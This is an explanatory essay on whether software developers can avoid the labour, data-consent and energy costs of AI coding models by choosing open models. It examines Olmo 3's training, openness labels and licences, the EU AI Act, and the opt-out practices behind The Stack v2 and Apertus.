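# Can software developers avoid the labour, data and environmental costs of AI by choosing open models?

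## What goes into a coding model, and what would it mean to avoid its costs?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training process adjusts as the model processes an enormous collection of writing. Program code is also text, so such a model can draft functions, explain error messages and fix bugs. A coding model is one that people use for this work.

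Training a coding model takes text and code that other people wrote, some human labour to turn the result into a usable assistant, and a lot of hardware and electricity. Many programmers dislike how AI companies obtain these things. Some refuse to use the models at all, while others hope to avoid the problem by using open models, which anyone can download and run. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on how a model is made.

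### One model from start to finish

Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its makers published almost everything about it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, released it in November 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It is a general-purpose model, and coding is one of its main targets. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each stage of its production in *Olmo 3*.

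The team first collected text, starting with 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which came to 252.6 billion documents. They added academic PDFs that their own crawler had fetched, and source code from GitHub, which hosts a large share of open-source projects. The code came through a dataset called The Stack v2 and then through Stack-Edu, a selection from it that favours instructive code. The suppliers are therefore people who write web pages, papers and programs. They also bear the first cost, since Ettinger and colleagues describe no step at which anyone asks or pays them. The PDF crawler did identify itself, stay out of paywalled material and obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners list what crawlers should leave alone. Under this opt-out arrangement, work is included unless the site's owner, who may not be the author, objects. An opt-in arrangement would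 leave work out until its author agreed.

Software discarded 84.6% of the web documents as unsuitable for training, including spam, adult content and pages in languages other than English. It then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents. Human work is mentioned only briefly at this stage. Annotators helped decide which kinds of PDF expose private information, and Google's Gemma models then sorted the PDFs.

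The finished mix has 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Web pages make up 76.1% of it, PDFs 13.6% and GitHub code 6.89%. The mix relies on programmers more than that last figure suggests, because the team repeated much of the code. They had 137 billion tokens of code and put 409 billion into the mix, so the average piece of code appears about three times.

In pretraining, the long first stage of learning, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the software compares each prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 processors and another 35 days on 1,024. Ai2 pays for the computing, but some of the harm falls on people who live near the data centres and power stations, and on everyone exposed to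 a warmer climate.

Towards the end of training, the team switched to a smaller, richer mix of 100 billion tokens. Much of it is synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it. A tenth is Python code from GitHub that a model cleaned up and rewrote, and about 6% is quiz questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made from Reddit threads.

At this point the model can continue a file but makes a poor assistant. Later training stages, called post-training, turn it into a useful one. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons step by step before answering, starts this stage by imitating about 2.25 million worked examples. For one large set of Python problems, the team had QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write up to 16 answers to each problem, and kept the answers that passed tests OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had generated. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation.

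The model then learns from rankings. Many companies have paid people to say which of two answers is better. For Olmo 3 Think, the team instead took the preferred answer from a Qwen model (also Alibaba's) with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, assuming the bigger model would usually do better.

In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and rewards make it more likely to repeat what worked. For code, the reward comes from running the program against test cases. The team tried rewarding programs according to the share of tests they passed, and also tried rewarding only programs that passed every test. About 23,000 of the roughly 105,000 problems in this stage concerned code. Generating the attempts took roughly five times as much processor capacity as learning from them.

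Companies that build coding agents, which edit a whole project and run its tools, also turn real repositories into exercises for their models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes the method. The company takes pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from GitHub, has an agent rebuild the software around them, and checks that the known fix passes the tests. If it does, the model is given the same bug to fix. Here too, the exercise relies on a programmer's work, in this case that of the person who first fixed the bug.

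QwQ, Qwen and GPT-4.1 each went through its own post-training, and Olmo 3 depends on whatever labour and data went into them. It therefore seems hasty to conclude from all this that Olmo 3 needed almost no paid human judgement.

Ai2 released Olmo 3's weights along with its data, code and intermediate versions. After release, users can run the finished model to get output, which is called inference, on whatever machine they choose. In its release announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promises models that run on "everything from laptops to research clusters". Whoever runs the machine pays for its electricity.

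The main run, from the start of training to the final evaluation, took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Ai2 later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors to produce version 3.1. The $2.75 million excludes most of the compute the team had already used to work out the recipe on smaller models, including experiments, failed runs and comparisons. *SERA* (2026), also from Ai2, reports a coding agent that cost $2,000 to train. That figure can mislead even more, because the method fine-tunes an existing 32-billion-parameter model on examples from a teacher model, and the $2,000 leaves out the cost of training either one.

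### The three costs

The data cost is that model builders take people's work without permission or payment. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) notes that copyright protects much of the web under most legal systems, and cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote the training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Software is a more complicated case because so much of it carries a licence that allows reuse. A permissive licence such as MIT or BSD allows nearly anything, usually provided that the author's notice stays attached. A copyleft licence such as the GPL also lets people change and share the code, but they must share derived works on the same terms.

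Somebody who picked one of these licences in 2009 may not have agreed to the training of language models. Kandpal and colleagues favour using licensed material, but concede that an open licence does not show that the owner had this use in mind. Even to ask whether owners agreed to the training of a particular model, one needs its provenance, which is the documented origin of the training material and the terms on which the makers obtained it.

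The labour cost is work done for low pay, on insecure contracts, or with disturbing material and no support. It falls on data workers, whom companies pay to write, label, rank or check material for training and testing. Peter Mawhorter, of Wellesley College, lists the ingredients of a large model and finds human work in two of them, producing the raw data and filtering out its "scummy parts". An unpaid programmer whose repository ends up in a training set has also, in a sense, worked for the model, but the complaint is mostly about permission, so it counts as a data cost.

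The environmental cost covers energy, water and hardware. Retter (2026), in *What does AI mean for Open Source?*, divides it into manufacturing the equipment, building the data centres and operating them. Manufacturing involves mines and factories, often far from users. Construction and operation affect people nearby through polluted water, heat and noise. Training and inference both account for part of the cost at each stage.

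### Four kinds of model

Users can find out more about these costs for some kinds of model than for others. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its maker's servers. Developers can send it requests and receive answers, but they cannot download its weights or inspect its training data.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of what else its maker discloses. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B is a current example. According to *small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, an essay on the researcher Colin Raffel's website, it scores around the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from 2025, on one index of benchmarks.

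A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate versions. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, presents five small, fully open models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. These are base models, without the post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

Training data that anyone can read may still have been used without its authors' permission. Stella Biderman, in *Building Public Data for LLMs*, explains that a dataset has one licence for the collection and separate licences for the documents inside it. She says Ai2's Dolma is openly licensed as a collection, but three of its four main components are proprietary.

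There is therefore a fourth and much smaller class, fully open models trained only on openly licensed data. Such data consists of works in the public domain and works whose owners have licensed anyone to use, change and share them for any purpose. The example here is Comma v0.1, which Kandpal and colleagues built. It has 7 billion parameters and comes in two versions, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Its makers also excluded text written by other language models, because nobody has established what licence such text can carry. Comma performs comparably to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and 2, which date from 2023, so a developer who picks it gives up a good deal of ability.

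A model can belong to any of these classes whatever its makers paid their data workers and however much power they used.

### "I run an open model on my own machine"

Programmers discussing AI often argue that if they run an open model on their own machine, they have no part in AI's labour, data and environmental costs. On the Linux news site LWN, a commenter gave care for the environment as the reason for self-hosting, and roc (2026), in *Well this is interesting*, replied that a data centre would most likely do the same work with less power. That exchange covers only inference, the use of a trained model. *Can I ethically use LLMs?*, a programmer's blog post, separates the energy of use from the energy of training. Moving a model to a laptop changes where it is used but does not change the energy used to train it.

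The argument also may not describe what many developers actually do. *but what about video games?* (2026), a blog post by a self-described "inveterate AI hater", predicts that developers who accept AI coding in principle will use the best closed models "for now anyway", telling themselves that they can always switch to open weights later. That may well be true of many people, but it is not an objection to those who do switch.

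Defenders of local models tend to combine several claims. In *Saying it uses less power that a toaster is not much*, an online discussion, one writes that training is "only a one time cost anyway", that the training data was all "available in the public domain", and that ethical generative AI therefore exists. The first claim is about what using a model adds after it has been trained. The second is about how the model was made, and may confuse text that is free of copyright with text that is merely free to read. The conclusion is a moral claim, and does not follow from either of the others without further argument.

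So separation, the idea that a developer can use a model without sharing in the costs of its training, is really three theses.

Causal separation is the thesis that using a model adds nothing to the cost of that model or of later ones. The data centre has already used the electricity for training, and the crawler has already copied the code. An accountant may still assign each user a training share, which is the part of a model's training cost attributed to one user or one use, but dividing the cost this way does not show that any user increased it. The more serious worry is that using a model encourages the next training run.

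Provenance separation is the thesis that the makers of a particular model did not incur a given cost. Companies and projects assert this, or something close to it, when they publish an ethical-sourcing claim, a public statement that they made a model with acceptable data, labour or environmental practices. The thesis needs checking separately for each cost. There is a decent case that it holds for Comma v0.1 on data. It cannot strictly hold for any model on energy, because all training uses energy, so makers can claim only that the amount and source were acceptable.

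Moral separation is the thesis that the user is not answerable for the cost, whether or not somebody incurred it.

These can be completely independent of each other. For example, a developer might maintain a small software library with the help of a downloaded model, and the facts about the model's maker could differ from case to case.

Suppose the maker of an open model copied code against its authors' stated wishes, underpaid its data workers and then went bankrupt. If no successor is coming and nobody counts the downloads, a developer who uses the model adds nothing to the harm, so causal separation holds. Provenance separation fails because the model was still made this way. Whether moral separation also fails depends on the disputed principle that someone who knowingly profits from a wrong owes something to its victims. If that principle is right, the developer is answerable for the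 harm despite not having added to it.

Now suppose instead that the maker asked and paid every contributor, treated its data workers well and trained the model on a modest amount of renewable power. But it treats every download as demand for a bigger successor, and has announced that it will scrape whatever it can reach to build one. Provenance separation more or less holds for the model on the developer's laptop, but causal separation fails because using the model helps to bring about new costs. A developer who has read the announcement and keeps downloading the updates can hardly deny responsibility for those costs.

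Or the maker might behave as badly as the bankrupt one, stay in business because its model is downloaded so often, and forge consent forms, pay records and an auditor's approval. The harm is then real, and the developer's use adds to it. But on most views of responsibility, a developer who checked the documents with ordinary care and had no reason for suspicion is not to blame, at least until the forgery is discovered.

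## What does an "open" label guarantee about how a model was made?

To test provenance separation for a particular model, a developer needs to know where its maker got the data, how it treated its workers and how much power it used. For most models, the word "open" doesn't provide even part of this information, because it describes the licence on the weights. That licence is an arrangement between the maker and the people who later use the model. The programmers whose code was used in training and the people who ranked the model's answers are not parties to it.

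### What a licence on weights settles

OpenMDW is a permissive licence written specifically for AI models. It comes from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. Anyone who receives a model under OpenMDW may do what they like with the "Model Materials", meaning the model and whatever data, documentation and software come with it. If they pass these on, they must keep the licence text and the notices of origin. The licence puts no limits on the model's output.

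It also makes the recipient "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the model, including copyright. If the maker trained on code whose authors object, that is now partly the downloader's problem. Disclaimers of this kind have been normal in software licences for decades, but they mean that a permissive licence is not evidence that anyone has sorted out the permissions.

The maker also decides what to include in the release. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), published on the OpenMDW licence's own website, counts 48 groups of models from 12 publishers that use the licence. It describes the licence as covering the materials an organisation "chooses to release", so a company that publishes only the weights can use it.

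In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted version 1.1 of the licence on the Linux Foundation's behalf to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that approves software licences as open source. Maffulli (2026) wrote in the same email thread that the main objection was to a clause that ends the rights of anyone who sues over patents or copyright in the model. The older Apache 2.0 licence has a similar clause, but only for patent suits. One defender of the change, also writing in *For Approval*, argued that a company like SCO, which sued IBM in 2003 over code in Linux, could still sue but would lose its licence to the material it was suing over. Josh Berkus thought the OSI's reviewers would have accepted the clause without much argument ten years earlier, before language models. Fontana (2026), who was on the OSI's board at the time, doubted this.

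The people with a grievance about language models now include programmers. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer in the thread, wrote that probably every line of free software is in every language model, and that many of its developers believe this is unlawful. Smith (2026) replied that authors may eventually have a claim only over the copies companies made for training, which would have nothing to do with the licence on the finished model. Chestek (2026) wants reviewers to ask whether a licence encourages people to share software. That may be a good test, but it concerns what happens after a model is released.

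### Standards that ask for more than weights

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, released as version 1.0 in October 2024, goes further. To meet it, a maker must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information".

Data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. It includes a complete description of all the training data, including where it came from, how the maker obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled and filtered. The maker must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties and say where to get it, but does not have to release the data itself.

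The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not require developers to publish all their training data, partly for legal reasons. The main example in its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, is medical AI, where the law may let a developer train on records but not publish them. Even "public domain" means different things in different countries. The OSI argues in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that a duty to publish everything would put open source at a disadvantage against companies that disclose nothing. It also argues that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need its training data, and that requiring all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained on open data (Comma v0.1 is one).

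The OSI writes in its answers that data which anyone may reshare "must be shared", but its definition requires only that such data be listed. The OSI also points out that a user who dislikes the non-public part of a dataset can leave it out and retrain the model. Few developers will do that, since the main training run for Olmo 3 was priced at $2.75 million.

Data information is still close to what a provenance check needs. A developer could learn from it that a model was trained on GitHub code and how the maker got that code. The label doesn't guarantee that the programmers who wrote the code agreed to this, since the OSI states that its definition does not "specifically guide or enforce" ethical development practices. No one polices the label either. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition, but the OSI does not treat their results as certifications and will not review individual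 models. Five models passed, including Pythia and an early OLMo. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, and the volunteers thought the coding model StarCoder2 would probably pass with a different licence.

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) instead sorts releases into three classes, according to which of 17 components the maker has published:

- **Class III**, the lowest, requires the architecture, final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and two short documents that summarise the model and its data.
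- **Class II** adds the code for training, testing and running the model, along with the evaluation data.
- **Class I** adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and intermediate versions of the weights.

The framework counts a Class III model as "open", but acknowledges that outsiders cannot confirm all of the maker's claims from such a release. Even in Class I, the datasets may carry "any license" or none, so publishing them is not evidence that the maker had permission to use the data.

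Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, considered a stricter rule. Its free software guidelines determine what may go into "main", the core section of its software archive. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou, with eight seconders, proposed that Debian treat a model released without its original training data or training program as failing those guidelines, however free its licence (Debian, *General Resolution*, 2025).

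In a reader's comment on LWN, *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, geofft (2025) compared Zhou's draft with a rival one by Thorsten Glaser. Glaser's draft would have treated a model's output as derived from its training data, so a program written with help from a non-free model could not have entered main either. geofft called this "hugely impractical", given how many contributors already use such tools.

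The same comment points to a gap in Zhou's draft, which ruled out models trained on data that is private, proprietary or inaccessible to the public. A lot of code can be read by anyone but is not free to reuse, and a model trained on unlicensed public code might have passed. Another participant, Ian Jackson, read the proposal more strictly, as requiring the training data itself to be fit for main, which would have closed the gap. Zhou withdrew the proposal before a vote, and Debian adopted neither draft.

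### Models that are open in name

Many makers use the word "open" without meeting any of these standards. Critics call this open-washing. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes it as trying to influence regulators and customers by marketing a system as open while withholding the parts that outsiders would need to scrutinise or reuse it.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024), which examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers described as open. It rated each one open, partial or closed on 14 points, including training data, source code, documentation and licence. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered model weights and little else. Systems from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral ranked low, and some systems were barely more open than ChatGPT.

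Meta called Llama 2 "open source", but its paper described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and gave little further detail. For post-training, Meta used more than a million human comparisons between answers, which it did not release. Developers cannot tell from the weights who made those comparisons or what those people earned. The BigScience research project disclosed much more about its model BloomZ, documenting the data for both pre-training and post-training and publishing a peer-reviewed estimate of the carbon footprint.

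Liesenfeld and Dingemanse want people to grade openness on many points instead of declaring a model open or closed. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the OSI's forum, they warned that a single definition gives companies a single target for lobbying. They compared it to fair trade coffee, arguing that multinationals adopted the standard and then diluted it. I think a graded score is better, but a total can mislead too. The audit weighted all 14 points equally, so a model could score zero on training data and make up some of the loss with a good software package. For somebody who cares about data, the data columns are more useful than the total.

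The same researchers now run the European Open Source AI Index (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025), which covers 15 features. Its August 2026 list puts YuLan-Mini, Apertus, BLOOMZ and Olmo at the most open end and Qwen, Grok 2 and Lumo at the least open end. Qwen's position also matters for Olmo 3, which uses data distilled from Alibaba's models, because Ai2 cannot disclose how Alibaba made them.

Disclosure does not seem to be improving across the industry. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reports that the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large AI companies on what they reveal, recorded improvements in 2024 and renewed declines in 2025.

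In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker accept that a handful of very open systems offer real transparency and can be reused and extended. Their broader complaint is that only a few organisations, nearly all of them large companies, can afford to build a big model from scratch, and that publishing weights does not change this. They add that these companies benefit from the unpaid labour of open-source contributors who improve what the companies release.

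Even a complete release requires some trust. Training is not exactly repeatable on ordinary systems, so an outsider who reruns a published recipe gets slightly different weights and cannot prove that the maker used the listed data. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a model and a tool that exactly reproduces any single step of its training, so that many volunteers could each check a small part of the run.

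### What weights alone are good for

Defenders of open-weight models can accept nearly all of this and still prefer them to closed ones. A developer can run the model on private hardware and know where their own data goes, as *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) points out. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) lists privacy, customisation and cost among the advantages. Researchers can also retrieve the same weights years later and rerun an experiment, although *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* cautions that an exact rerun also depends on software, hardware and settings.

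These are good reasons to choose an open-weight model, but they concern what the user gains after release. The weights are poor evidence of how the model was made. Smith notes that, in studies of literary works, it often took a lot of prompting to get a model to reproduce recognisable training text.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires makers to disclose some information about their models, whether or not they call them open. While the law was still in draft, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse objected that it exempted makers of openly licensed models from providing detailed documentation and gave them a vaguer duty to summarise the training content. The Act adopted in 2024 kept that basic arrangement.

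Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Both duties apply to open-source models. The European Commission's template for the summary calls for the main datasets and, for crawled material, the most heavily used web domains. A programmer who finds GitHub's domain on the list still does not know whether the model was trained on their repository.

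Makers must also keep technical documentation for regulators, including the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and give information to companies that build on the model. Open-source models are exempt from both duties if the licence is free and open-source and the maker publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* says OpenMDW is intended to fit the Act's wording on open licences. An open licence can therefore remove the only one of these duties that concerns energy for a smaller model. Developers lose little by this, because the energy figure would have gone to regulators, not the public.

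Under the Act's original timetable, these duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their makers began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Whether any label covers labour

No label or rule described here obliges a maker to disclose what it paid its data workers. The OSI's definition comes closest because it requires makers to describe their labelling procedures, but a maker could do that by explaining that three people ranked each answer, without saying who employed them. None of the 17 components in the Model Openness Framework or the 14 points in Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's audit concern working conditions.

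*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) checks whether companies disclose how they compensate data workers, where those workers are and what protections they have. It also checks whether companies disclose the energy and water used and the carbon emitted in the final training run, but not during development. But the index is an outside assessment, and a company that doesn't disclose this information can still call its model open.

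The table shows what each label or rule obliges a maker to disclose.

| Label or rule | Data | Labour | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence on weights, including OpenMDW | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Full description and sources, but not the data itself | Labelling procedures, but not pay or conditions | Nothing |
| Model Openness Framework, Classes III and II | Summary of the training data | Nothing | Nothing |
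| Model Openness Framework, Class I | The training datasets, under any licence or none | Nothing | Nothing |
| Debian's 2025 proposal (withdrawn) | The original training data | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, exempt open-source models | Public summary of training content | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, other general-purpose models | Public summary, with more detail for regulators | Nothing on pay or conditions | Known or estimated consumption, for regulators |

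## Was the code and text behind open models taken with permission?

When a maker discloses its training data, outsiders can check how far it respected the wishes of the people who wrote the code and text. Practices range from copying whatever a crawler can reach to using only what authors have offered. They differ most in what authors have to do to keep their work out of the training data.

| Practice | What keeps an author's work out |
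|---|---|
| Crawling regardless of terms | Keeping the work offline, or blocking the crawler |
| Crawling that honours robots.txt | A site owner who tells the crawler to stay away |
| Filtering by licence | A licence that the maker treats as restrictive |
| Filtering by licence, with an opt-out | The same, or a request that arrives in time |
| Using only openly licensed data | Not granting an open licence |
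| Opt-in | Doing nothing |

The rows are roughly ordered from least to most control for authors. The order is only rough because robots.txt suits web pages and licences suit code. A programmer with a project on GitHub cannot edit GitHub's robots.txt, and an ordinary web page rarely has a licence that a filter could detect. Developers can therefore follow different practices for the code and the text used in the same model.

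### Where some open models stand

Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder-Next, its open-weight model for coding agents, in early 2026. Stronger open-weight models have appeared since. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, just above the closed Claude Opus 5.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's data sources in broad terms. They include GitHub code in 370 programming languages, with about 600 billion tokens of it arranged as whole repositories, plus pull requests, code reviews and pages from Common Crawl. The team filtered out anomalous files and anything that overlapped with benchmarks, but the report's account of the data mentions no licence filter, opt-out or robots.txt check. Alibaba may have applied some of these, but developers have no way to find out, so they cannot confidently place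 the model above the bottom of the ladder.

Olmo 3's code came from The Stack v2, by way of Stack-Edu. The Stack v2 has a licence filter and an opt-out. Ai2's PDF crawler obeyed robots.txt, but most of the training mix is web pages from Common Crawl, and Ettinger and colleagues don't describe checking whether those sites had opted out since Common Crawl copied them.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS applied websites' recent bans on AI crawlers to older copies of their pages when building the training data for Apertus, a family of fully open models. A site may ban AI crawlers today while copies of its pages from ten years ago remain in public archives. According to *Apertus* (2025), dataset builders who consult robots.txt usually do so only when crawling. The Swiss team instead ranked web domains by how much text they supplied, took the top million English and the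 top million non-English ones, and fetched their January 2025 robots.txt files. Where a file barred AI crawlers, the team deleted the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

The rule still treats silence as permission. If a robots.txt file was unavailable, the team used the site's text, so a programmer whose old blog has gone offline cannot object. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images. Excluding the domains known to have opted out removes about 2% of the collection, while keeping only domains that appear in the team's robots.txt database would have removed about 96%. Even the domains in the database had not agreed to anything, so an opt-in rule would presumably leave less still.

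Version 1.5 also shows the limits of applying opt-outs to old crawls. Its makers say that when a page's owner opts out, they exclude earlier copies of the page too. But they built 1.5 by continuing to train the 1.0 models, so if a site was in the 1.0 data and opted out afterwards, its text had already influenced the weights, even though it is missing from the new data.

Obeying opt-outs seems to reduce a model's performance only slightly. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without the pages that robots.txt files now block, and found a minimal gap overall, though a noticeable one in medicine. The compliant models also memorised less copyrighted text. These results make it harder for other model makers to justify not checking robots.txt. The performance loss could grow, since more sites are opting out. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) counted 143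 crawlers and other bots that sites once admitted but have banned since November 2022, and 71 domains that now block all bots.

A robots.txt file is also only a request. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), an empirical study, states its finding in its title.

### How BigCode built The Stack v2

The Stack v2 is a code dataset made by BigCode, a research collaboration led by the software company ServiceNow and by Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. StarCoder2 and Olmo 3 use code from it, and Alibaba used it for the code-completion exercises in Qwen3-Coder-Next. BigCode's decisions about permission therefore affect models it did not help build. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how BigCode made the dataset.

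BigCode took its source code from Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code, rather than crawling GitHub itself. It used the archive as it stood on 6 September 2023 and extracted the latest archived version of each GitHub repository's main branch. The archive keeps projects that have since disappeared from GitHub, and BigCode warns in its lookup tool that the dataset may include some of them. Deleting a repository from GitHub was therefore not a reliable way to withdraw its code.

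BigCode next had to find out what licence each file had. It had no repository-level licence information for 96.93% of repositories, so it ran ScanCode, a licence detector, on files likely to mention a licence, such as LICENSE or README. It then applied each result to every file under the same path.

BigCode then kept the permissively licensed files and dropped those under copyleft or commercial licences. It also kept files with no licence, which the first version of The Stack had left out. This choice is the hardest to defend, because an author who attaches no licence keeps all rights by default. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a newsletter article about the dataset's successor, points out that such files give the public no right of reuse. Lozhkov and colleagues left out copyleft code partly because they were unsure how its community felt about training, and partly because there was relatively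 little of it. But they knew even less about the wishes of people who had attached no licence, since someone who picks the GPL has at least allowed strangers to reuse the code on certain conditions.

Many of the unlicensed files are probably coursework and abandoned experiments whose developers wouldn't mind their use. But this is a guess, and the opt-out was the only check on it.

Programmers can enter their GitHub username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack?", see which of their repositories are in the dataset, and request their removal. BigCode announced the StarCoder2 training run on X and set a deadline for requests. Lozhkov and colleagues give the deadline as 20 November 2023, but the dataset's page, BigCode's *The Stack v2*, gives it as 20 October. After the deadline, the team removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. This took 22,066 files out of the source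 code, while a malware scan of the training data removed nearly three times as many.

Earlier rounds drew even fewer opt-out requests. *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on BigCode's first model, reports nine by the end of October 2022. They covered 299 repositories, 161 of which were already excluded from the data because they had no permissive licence. By the time BigCode processed the data for the first StarCoder, 44 people had opted out, according to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice.

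The low take-up of the opt-out is very weak evidence of consent, because it would also be low if most people had never heard of the dataset. A post on X cannot have reached the owners of tens of millions of repositories. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) does provide some evidence that few people object. It describes interviews and workshops with people whose work was in the dataset. They liked the tool, and none of the interviewees wanted to opt out, but the same consultation recorded a preference for opt-in.

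The opt-out also doesn't work for some people who know about it. BigCode checks that the GitHub username on a request matches the owner of the repository. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a forum discussion among developers of the NixOS operating system, a contributor objects to being in the dataset but has no power to withdraw repositories that belong to the organisation. BigCode also kept only one copy of near-identical files, favouring repositories with more stars and forks. If that copy is in somebody else's repository, the original author's request will presumably not remove it. Lozhkov and colleagues did not apply opt-outs to documentation, Stack Overflow posts or academic papers.

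An opt-out does not change models that have already been trained. BigCode trained StarCoder2 on version 2.0.1 of the dataset, and later requests affect only later versions. *BigCode*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, acknowledges that some developers could not opt out before training, and that removing specific information from trained weights is still technically difficult. The project responded by continuing to update the dataset and requiring users to move to the newest permitted version. *The Stack* (2022) describes a plan to update the dataset every three months.

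Some programmers say their code was taken without permission. In *Legal issue(s)*, on the dataset's discussion page, AverseABFun complained that a request had gone unanswered for more than a year. arborelia found that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which contained repositories that version 2.1 had dropped. valknight, who had published a project without an open-source licence, demanded that distribution stop until it was removed. Hugging Face's staff replied with a link to the opt-out form, which promises removal from the next version.

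Hugging Face did not release that next version, The Stack v3, until July 2026. It has code from 224 million GitHub repositories. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* explains that the company crawled GitHub directly this time, and that the training set holds about 4.9 trillion tokens, compared with 550 billion for version 2. According to Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the dataset again contains only permissively licensed and unlicensed files, and authors can again ask for their code to be removed.

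Model makers who use these datasets can be stricter than BigCode was. For Apertus 1.0, the Swiss team took its code from the first version of The Stack, with opted-out files removed, and from a permissively licensed subset of version 2. But the code mix for Apertus 1.5 lists Stack-Edu itself, so some unlicensed files may have come back in unless the team's licence review caught them.

StarCoder2 therefore combines a licence filter with an opt-out, but both cover only its code, and the filter let through code from developers who had granted no licence. Of the models discussed so far, only Comma v0.1 uses only openly licensed data, and none is opt-in.

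### What a permissive licence leaves open

Suppose that BigCode had kept only permissively licensed files. There would still be three problems.

The MIT and BSD licences require copies of code to keep the authors' notices. A dataset can meet this condition, at least in principle, by recording where each file came from. Under the terms of use in BigCode's *the stack dedup*, users must follow the original licences, including any attribution clauses. But a trained model has no notices attached to what it has learned. If it reproduces a distinctive function, the developer using it does not see who wrote that function.

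BigCode made a search tool that compares generated code with the training set and returns any matches, so developers can credit the source. It works only for output that closely resembles its source. The Apertus team tried to prevent copying by not training the model to predict about 2% of the tokens, which makes it less likely to learn long passages word for word. This method means fewer authors have their work copied, but it doesn't give authors any credit.

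It is debatable how much the missing attribution matters. If a model has learned to write a loop from thousands of programs, there is no sensible notice to attach to the loop. The case for applying attribution conditions is stronger when the output is recognisably one person's work. Whether the conditions also apply to the copies a company makes for training is a legal question. Many authors would be unsatisfied with either answer, because credit was all they asked for in return for their work.

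The second problem is that many programmers chose their licences before anyone trained language models on code. In the NixOS discussion, one participant asks why anybody would contribute to an MIT-licensed project and then object to this use, given how much the licence allows. The question is fair, because people pick permissive licences so that they don't have to approve each use, and they know that some uses will surprise them. A programmer who found their MIT-licensed code in a missile guidance system could be upset, but could hardly say it was used without permission.

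What people agree to depends partly on what they could have imagined. A programmer who released a library in 2009 could expect others to copy it, fix it and perhaps sell it, but would not have expected a company to use it, along with nearly everything else on GitHub, to build a tool that might reduce demand for their own work. A permissive licence therefore seems to be good evidence that the author accepted reuse in general, but weak evidence that they accepted its use to train AI. One reason to offer an opt-out even for permissively licensed code is that it helps authors who change their minds.

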